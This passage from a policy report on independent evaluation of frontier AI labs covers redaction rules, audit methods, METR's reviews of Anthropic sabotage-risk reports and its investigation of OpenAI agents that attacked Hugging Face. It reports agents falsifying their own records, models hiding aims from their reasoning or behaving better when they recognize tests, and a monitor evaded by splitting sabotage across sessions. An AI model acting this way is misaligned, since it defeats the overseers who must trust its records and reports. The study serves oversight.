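5. The developer may redact only what falls on a closed list, such as personal data, model architecture and instructions for an attack. It may not redact failure rates, the existence of an incident, or the evaluator's conclusions.
6. The evaluator puts the redacted evidence in a confidential annex, which goes to the regulator and the developer's board at the same time as the developer's management receives it.
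7. The evaluator may always state that the developer withheld something material, and which conclusion it affects. The developer can't redact that statement.
8. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, the report comes out with the passage blacked out. The regulator, or a neutral person both sides chose before the review, reads the passage and decides within ten working days.

METR already uses a version of the seventh term. Its *Frontier Risk Report* stated that, except where noted, METR knew of "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If evaluators include that sentence whenever it is true, readers can learn something from its absence. In its review of the Sabotage Risk Report, METR (2026) also considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for each redaction. A person settling a dispute could start from that assessment.

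The time allowed for repairs also needs a limit. The hypothetical developer needs ten weeks to fix its monitor. If it could delay the whole report until then, the public would learn of the weakness only after the most dangerous period had passed. The evaluator could instead publish the 37% figure immediately and describe the attack method only in the annex. It could then publish the method once the fix is in place, or after 90 days if it isn't.

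The developer might still argue that publishing the 37% would help an attacker. While the neutral person considers this, the public report would say that the developer had withheld a figure, and that the evaluator would not have rejected the "low" rating without it. That statement would be of little use to an attacker, but regulators who read it would know to check the annex.

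## Carrying out the review

The field had no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in January 2026, so an evaluator with good access still has to choose a method. The procedure below combines their recommendations with METR's practice and a few additions. Its examples use the invented developer whose monitor caught 93% of planted sabotage attempts.

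### From questions to an opinion

An evaluator should fix its questions before it sees any results. It should ask specific questions, such as whether the developer ran every monitor test its framework requires, and whether the monitor is good enough for agents that can reach the build servers. "Is the monitor any good?" is too vague, because almost any result could support a yes. The evaluator should also write down which tests it will run and what result would count as a failure. The contract should still let it add questions, because some problems emerge only during the work.

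A compliance review can check whether the developer ran the required tests. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compare options for who does the review, what evidence the reviewer considers, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to hold the review. For each choice they suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could start small. They accept that these reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation.

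The evaluator then lists the report's claims and traces each one to its evidence. A main conclusion usually depends on several smaller claims, and the developer may not have stated all of them.

| Claim (invented) | Evidence in the full report | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches 93% of sabotage attempts | 372 of 400 planted attempts | The log of each attempt, and how staff chose them |
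| Agents would rarely split an attempt across sessions (unstated) | None | Records of how agents behave in real work |
| The fix needs ten weeks | None beyond the statement | The repair plan, and a talk with the engineer |
| The risk is low | The claims above | A reason to leave the agents' access unchanged until then |

The unstated claim matters most here, because the 93% detection rate depends on the mix of attempts that staff happened to plant. The monitor caught 11 of the 30 split attempts (36.7%) and 361 of the other 370 (97.6%). If s is the share of real attempts that agents split, the overall detection rate is 0.976 × (1 − s) + 0.367 × s. In the developer's test, s was 7.5%, which gives the 93% rate. If agents split half their attempts, the rate falls to 67%.

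Next, the evaluator makes a written request for anything missing and records each answer. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do. The evaluator can't read every log, so it takes a random sample. If 3% of the logs don't match the reported results, the chance that 100 randomly chosen logs would all match is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So if all 100 match, a mismatch rate above 3% is unlikely, but the sample could easily miss a rarer problem. This calculation doesn't apply if the developer picks the logs, because the sample is then no longer random.

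The evaluator should then repeat or vary the tests whose results could change the conclusion. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how staff ran or recorded it, and varying it can show that the original was too easy. In the invented case, 11 catches in 30 attempts are consistent with a true rate from roughly 22% to 54%, so the evaluator might run 300 more split attempts and then try splitting attempts across three or four sessions. It also needs to confirm that it is testing the same monitor the company uses.

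Interviews show whether the written answers match what people do. The evaluator should speak to the engineers who ran the tests as well as their managers, and ask which results worried them.

When METR compares the public version with the full one, it asks what kind of text the developer removed, whether the stated reasons fit, whether the balance between secrecy and transparency is reasonable, and whether any redaction bears on METR's own disagreements. A colleague who hasn't seen the full text could also read the public version and write down how serious the danger seems. If reading the full text then changes their assessment, the public version is misleading, even if the developer can defend each redaction.

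The evaluator's report should give the scope and anything it excluded, the conclusions and the level of confidence in them, the reasoning, and any recommendations. It should also record any objections the developer makes to the draft. In the invented case, the evaluator might be highly confident that the monitor catches most single-session attempts, and moderately confident that the risk isn't low while the agents can reach the build servers. The evaluator would add that it tested one version of the monitor for three weeks and didn't examine other safeguards. It would also state that the opinion lapses if, for example, the developer changes the monitor or gives the agents wider access.

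### METR's reviews for Anthropic

METR has followed much of this procedure in reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR began work on August 20, 2025, and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) nearly ten weeks later.

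METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR couldn't publish the answers, but its questions about one of them led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

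METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one employee. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm much about a whole company. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

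The pilot report's redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR found them reasonable on balance, and considered only those about the change in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 material to its assessment. It asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence against a dramatic jump in ability, and Anthropic added some details to the public text.

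Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about deception. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to leave such an aim out of its written reasoning, or to recognize a test without writing that it had. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

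An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections, which is good for safety. But someone who reads only the published review can't see how much weaker the first draft of Anthropic's argument was.

METR made this easier to see by publishing two reviews of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated February 11, 2026, and one of a revised text it received on March 3. The table compares METR's verdicts on Anthropic's four main claims.

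| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the February text | METR on the March text |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agrees; significant issues with the reasoning | Agrees |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
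| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Agrees; significant issues with the reasoning | Agrees; significant issues with the reasoning |

In February, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages could also produce them. That objection does not appear in the March review. METR remained uncertain about the third claim because the model might recognize artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed.

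METR nevertheless accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that commissions a review before release won't have that reassurance, so it might reasonably reach a different conclusion about an equally good report.

Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text greatly affected METR's conclusions.

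Some of the more revealing information came from private correspondence and appeared in neither version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which largely satisfied METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

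METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included this information in the report. A regulator should ask its evaluator to make that assessment, because comparing the public and unredacted versions can't reveal information missing from both.

### Six days at OpenAI

Investigating an incident is harder than reviewing a finished report, because the developer may still be working out what happened. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, less than a month after METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

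The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking contributed. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the one about the test.

Under the agreement, the review did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The researchers could therefore describe the attack in detail but couldn't say whether OpenAI had dealt with the cause.

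They also had to work with incomplete records for most of the investigation. The original plan was for a single visit.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The vast majority of the relevant activity |

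METR discovered the gap by comparing two sets of records. It took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI found three more, then ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited METR back and provided a much fuller set of transcripts. When METR repeated the exercise with 100 new messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

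Other evaluators should copy this check. METR had offered to publish using the smaller set, with a warning about the gaps, and at first OpenAI preferred that to spending the time needed to collect everything. The fuller set changed the findings, showing, for example, that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. METR saw no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out.

The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They also couldn't test the main model in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

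The three researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries contained errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. METR didn't catch it lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The count of traced messages is therefore stronger evidence than the report's account of what the agents intended, which relies more on the AI's selection and interpretation.

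OpenAI let METR give a general description of the engagement's scope and terms but could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR again stated that its report notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

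Beyond redaction, OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. By contrast, Anthropic made no changes when it checked the 2025 pilot review for confidential information, and METR said the process hadn't changed the review's tone or conclusions.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that these worries "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It stood by its substantive claims and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell from it which passages would have been harsher. A regulator should give more weight to the report's counts and documented events than to its praise.

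Shortly before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. Better still, they could remove parts of the data and see whether the behavior changes. Such experiments could help explain the cause, which the agreement left out.

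### How much confidence a review can support

Both cases produced useful findings, but neither could rule out deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to make such limits explicit. The costs below are their estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment; abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
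| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
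| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The level measures confidence in the finding, good or bad, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Higher levels also reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one part and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a chat window and still help with one when a customer connects it to other software.

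METR's pilot review fits AAL-1 best. It had some features of AAL-2, such as access to the unredacted report and a staff interview, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's answers. The OpenAI investigation had a lot of direct evidence about one incident but very little about the rest of the company, so its depth doesn't justify a higher level for OpenAI as a whole.

A regulator should choose the audit level according to what it suspects. If it thinks a developer has made an honest mistake in a test, an AAL-1 review may be enough to find it. If it thinks the developer is hiding results, AAL-1 is a poor choice because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit if it lasts for months and includes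 the necessary logs and decision records.

### Audit cards and signs of a weak review

Readers can judge a review only if they know how the evaluator carried it out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that discloses who the evaluators were, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and how their work was reviewed. Most of the evaluation reports studied in the paper left out important context, such as evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

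An audit card for the OpenAI investigation would list the free computing credits, the seven questions, the lack of access to the main model and OpenAI's redaction rights. METR's report contains all of this, but readers have to search a long document to find it. A one-page card would also make it harder for a company to cite the investigation as proof that its safeguards work, since it would list safeguards among the excluded subjects.

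A regulator should be wary of a review if the developer set its scope, especially if the scope excludes the event or system that caused concern. The same applies if the evaluator had no access to the model in question, or only to a version with different safeguards. Other warning signs are a developer selecting all the logs and interviewees, an evaluator only rerunning the developer's own tests, and nobody checking whether the records were complete. The worst sign is a favorable opinion without stated limits, because readers can't tell which of these problems the review had.

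A review with one such sign can still be useful. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and the main model was unavailable, but METR disclosed both facts and measured how complete its data were. A shorter report that only declared OpenAI's account "independently confirmed" would have been easier to read but much less useful. If a review lacks this information, the regulator can ask the evaluator what it requested and didn't get, who chose the evidence, and what finding would have changed its opinion.

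## How choosing the evaluator biases the result

Anthropic and OpenAI decided which outsiders could review their models in 2025 and 2026. Evaluator shopping is when a developer uses that power to get a more favorable finding. It can take four forms, some of which work even if every evaluator is honest.

### Four ways to shop

The simplest way for a developer to bias the result is to pick a lenient evaluator. Suppose Evaluator A passes any sabotage monitor that catches at least 90% of all attempts, while Evaluator B fails any monitor that misses most attempts of any one kind. The invented developer's monitor, which caught 93% of attempts overall but only 37% of those split across two sessions, would pass with A and fail with B. Both standards are defensible, and a developer that has read the evaluators' earlier reports can predict their verdicts before hiring either.

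A developer can also commission several evaluations and show the public or the regulator only the most favorable one. It might describe the others as pilots or as advice to its engineers so that they don't count as reviews.

Replacing or excluding a critical evaluator takes longer to benefit the developer. The developer can end a contract after a harsh report, refuse the evaluator access to the next model, or never admit an evaluator known to be strict. It may need to do this only once, because other evaluators will notice.

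Finally, a developer can narrow the scope of the review until the result is favorable. If the contract covers only whether the monitor catches sabotage attempted within a single session, the evaluator will correctly report that it caught 361 of 370 attempts, or 98%. Even the strictest evaluator would report the same figure, so a regulator who checks only the evaluator's independence will not notice that the scope was too narrow.

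### The best of several honest results

Suppose a model is unsafe, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it, independently of the others. The chance that all n evaluators fail it is 0.9^n, so the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 10% with one evaluator, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The evaluators make ordinary mistakes, and the developer's staff may believe that the one favorable report used the best method.

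| Evaluators commissioned | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass, independent errors | The same chance, with a partly shared error | How many times likelier a safe model is to get a pass, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 1.5 |

If each evaluator passes a safe model 90% of the time, as assumed in the last column, a pass from the only evaluator is fairly strong evidence of safety, but a pass picked as the best of ten results is hardly evidence at all. A reader who doesn't know how many evaluations the developer commissioned can't tell how strong the evidence from a published pass is.

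Real evaluators use some of the same tests and methods, so their errors aren't independent. The third column assumes a 5% chance that a flaw in a shared test fools all of them. If that doesn't happen, each evaluator errs independently, at a rate that keeps its total chance of error at 10%. If the evaluators shared every error, hiring ten would give the developer no better chance of a pass than hiring one.

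Shared errors make shopping for a lenient evaluator less rewarding, but they also make publishing every result a weaker protection against it. If each of five evaluators has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model and their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. With the partly shared error, it is about 1 in 20. A regulator who sees five passes should therefore ask whether the evaluators used different methods.

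AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asks developers to bring in several organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This would involve as many evaluators as shopping for a lenient one, but readers would see the failures as well as the passes.

### The incentive to please

An evaluator that wants more work from a developer also has a reason to be lenient. In money terms, leniency pays when

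(fall in the chance of renewal after a bad finding) × (value of future business) > (chance of detection) × (loss if detected).

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad finding would reduce an evaluator's chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, future business with the developer is worth $20 million, and leniency has a 5% chance of being detected. The expected gain from leniency is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. Honesty is more profitable only if the evaluator would lose more than $6 million ÷ 0.05, or $120 million, when caught.

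Few evaluators have that much to lose. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord. An evaluator with $20 million of future business from each would have $120 million at stake, so even losing every client would only cancel out the gain from leniency. Lawsuits could add to the loss, but the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from most of them. Better detection would help more. If the chance of being caught rose from 5% to 30%, a loss of just over $20 million would deter leniency.

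The prospect of repeat business can influence evaluators even if they never deliberately weigh it. A review involves many small decisions, such as whether to call a weakness "significant" or "minor", and an evaluator who worries about next year's contract may settle the close ones in the client's favor. Developers could also make the market more lenient by rehiring the milder evaluators, even if no evaluator changed its standards.

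Even unpaid evaluators can depend on developers inviting them back, because a non-profit that exists to study frontier models needs access to those models for much of its work. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, but it still worried that harsh criticism would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

### What the credit-rating models add

Economists have studied a similar problem in credit ratings, where a company that sells bonds or other investments usually pays the agency that rates them. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (2009), Skreta and Veldkamp model sellers who see several ratings and disclose only the most favorable before auctioning their assets. Sellers gain little from this when the assets are simple, because the ratings are similar, but they have a reason to shop for ratings once the assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ. The agencies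 in the model report truthfully, so the disclosed ratings are inflated only because sellers choose which ones to disclose.

Complexity increases the bias by making honest scores vary more. If honest scores are normally distributed around the true value, the highest of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations too high. That is about 2 points when the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 17 points when it is 15.

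Tests of frontier models are closer to the complex case. Two honest evaluators could easily have published different figures for GPT-5.4, since METR's estimate roughly halved when it excluded the runs that exploited a shortcut.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that can also lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default, with probability p. The agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the investment and proposes a rating. The seller pays only if it chooses to buy the rating. Since nobody buys a bad rating, the agency earns a fee only from good ratings.

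Some of the model's investors are sophisticated and understand this conflict of interest, while the others are trusting and take ratings at face value. If the agency gives an investment a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on, so it loses its future profits, R.

If the agency's signals are right with probability e and bad investments default with probability p, an investment with a bad signal has an e × p chance of defaulting and exposing a false rating. The agency loses R if that happens, so it inflates the rating when its fee is greater than e × p × R. For example, if e is 0.8, p is 0.2 and R is $50 million, the agency will sell a good rating for any fee above $8 million.

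The model predicts more ratings inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and the chance of exposure is lower, and for important clients, whether they return often or sell large issues. More accurate signals about asset quality don't necessarily reduce inflation. They make exposure more likely, but they also make trusting investors willing to pay more for a rated asset, so the agency can charge more for a false rating.

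The result that matters most for AI is that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two rating agencies than with one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the seller can shop for ratings and publish only the better one. Paying agencies in advance, whatever they find, would remove their reason to inflate ratings but wouldn't stop sellers from shopping for them.

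This is a problem for proposals that rely on competing IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes supporters' argument that private verifiers know the technology better than any government agency and that competition disciplines them. But if developers select and pay the verifiers, competition may reward the ones that developers like best.

But competition isn't always harmful. In an earlier model of banks that advise investors about the banks' own products, the same three economists found that competition reduced overselling. They attribute the difference partly to a seller's ability to buy ratings from both agencies. The question for an IVO system is therefore whether verifiers have to compete for the developer's approval.

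The analogy with credit ratings is imperfect because AI evaluators don't usually charge a fee that is due only for a pass, and the FRONTIER Act would forbid such fees for compliance audits. But the repeat business in the calculation above still gives evaluators a weaker version of the same incentive. Readers who see only that a model was "independently reviewed" are also in much the same position as the trusting investors.

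### When auditors stop looking

An evaluator that favors no one can still be useless, because good testing is expensive. In *Both eyes open* (2024), Bova and co-authors study what payments would make auditors invest in good testing. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and simulate 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. The companies observe the choice, and each can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its auditor is high-quality.

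In the main simulations, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does. High-quality auditing costs more, so its net profit before any government payment is −1, compared with 0 for low-quality auditing. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart. If it pays them all the same amount, low-quality auditing remains more profitable.

In a simulated market, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch leads to bad auditors and unsafe companies. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and receives a payoff of −1. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

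A better rule in the model is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it missed unsafe behavior. Companies that respond to good auditing now behave safely when they have a good auditor, who earns −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. With a bad auditor, they behave unsafely, and the auditor loses the payment and ends up with 0. Good auditing is therefore more profitable, and many, but not all, simulated auditors choose it. The rule works less well with only 10 AI companies, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers.

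The scheme also depends on companies behaving more safely when they are audited well. If they are unsafe regardless, a good auditor keeps the payment only 36% of the time and has an expected payoff of about −0.57, so it would do better to stop trying. The government also needs its own staff to find out about unsafe behavior that auditors missed.

In Bova and co-authors' simulations, companies can react to an auditor's quality but can't choose the auditor. If they could, companies that wanted to be unsafe would presumably choose one that never caught anybody. The model is therefore better evidence against bounties than for letting developers choose from a licensed list.

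### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Reputation gives evaluators a reason to be honest, but it may not be enough. Credit-rating executives have often argued that their business depends on their reputation, and AI evaluators could argue the same, since an evaluator caught flattering a client would lose its credibility. But in Bolton and colleagues' model, which includes the loss of reputation, agencies still inflate ratings whenever the fee is high enough.

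Reputation is also a weak deterrent when the danger is rare. If the chance that a bad investment defaults falls from 20% to 1%, the expected cost of lying in the earlier example falls from $8 million to $400,000. Similarly, a lenient evaluator of an AI model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe will usually get away with it, because the catastrophe usually won't happen. Even the $400,000 figure overstates the deterrent, because the example assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. After an AI accident, outsiders might never learn what the evaluator had known.

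How well reputation deters leniency also depends on what the evaluator is judging. Once a model is public, thousands of people can test it, and if an evaluator badly underestimated its abilities, they will probably expose the mistake within weeks. But few outsiders can check a judgment about an internal monitor or a redacted incident. Other experts are therefore least able to catch a lenient review of an unredacted report, even though the public depends most on the evaluator there.

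An evaluator also has a reputation among developers, who may value discretion and a cooperative manner, so it could lose work if it is publicly known for severity. Bolton and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds trust by being accurate, then exploits that trust by selling inflated ratings. An evaluator's good record may therefore be weak evidence about its next report if the amount at stake has risen sharply.

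Money isn't evaluators' only motive. Many work for non-profits because they are worried about AI, and they would regard a false reassurance as a failure even if nobody caught them. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reputation and conviction probably prevent crude falsification, but they are less reliable protection against softened wording or a question left out of the contract.

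### What AI developers have done so far

The clearest documented example of a narrower scope comes from OpenAI. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior in OpenAI's models and asked to analyze internal incidents. In November, the two agreed on a first assessment that covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines". A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

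This doesn't show that OpenAI was shopping. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run, the run is important, and a company might start small because of security or limited staff time. OpenAI also disclosed the difference. Proving shopping would require evidence that OpenAI left out the other topics because it expected bad findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed in its terms with Apollo not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, which is some evidence against that motive, at least on paper.

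OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend to follow their six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for a second engagement, which gives it an incentive to please OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo and OpenAI have already worked together to stress-test OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert controls. The earlier work makes Apollo unusually well qualified, but Apollo may be reluctant to conclude that its own tests missed something.

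Goodfire has the most awkward position of the four. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a harsh report reduced the chance of a future $5 billion sale by one percentage point, Goodfire's owners would lose an expected $50 million, far more than any plausible evaluation fee. Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners care about other things. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so a regulator should treat it more as technical help than as an independent review.

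Anthropic has published sensible criteria for choosing evaluators, but it also decides who meets them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company under review. The other criteria, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, are freedom to publish and access that extends to training and safeguards. Clubic also reports that METR's embedded team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

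Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't meet the standard of independence required of accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. This last criticism is hard to answer. The social ties show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that it changed any finding, and METR's published objections to Anthropic's reasoning are some evidence that it didn't.

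In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could deprive evaluators of information even if the firings were justified and OpenAI keeps the same evaluators.

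None of these cases is a proven instance of evaluator shopping. Reuters reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them, but it doesn't identify a case where the choice changed a result. The lack of proof is only weak reassurance, because developers and evaluators have published little about how they came to work together.

Staufer and colleagues, who proposed audit cards, scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed information in nine categories. On a scale of 0 to 2, the average for how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Seventeen reports disclosed nothing about it, including all seven from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute. The scores measure disclosure, not misconduct, and METR's 2026 reviews are more open. But readers of most of those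 20 reports could not have told whether a developer had commissioned only one evaluation or had commissioned five and published one.

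## Evidence from pollution audits, vehicle tests, credit ratings and accounting

Researchers don't seem to have compared ways of appointing AI evaluators yet. But factories, car owners, bond issuers and listed companies have chosen and paid their own inspectors for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment in Gujarat, India.

### The factory experiment in Gujarat

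In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure the pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports.

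The system failed anyway. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably skipped the measurements. Their report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

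The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers let 240 plants go on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it found.
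3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that had chosen their own auditors, without warning those auditors.

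| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of smoke particles that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal and backchecks did not | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

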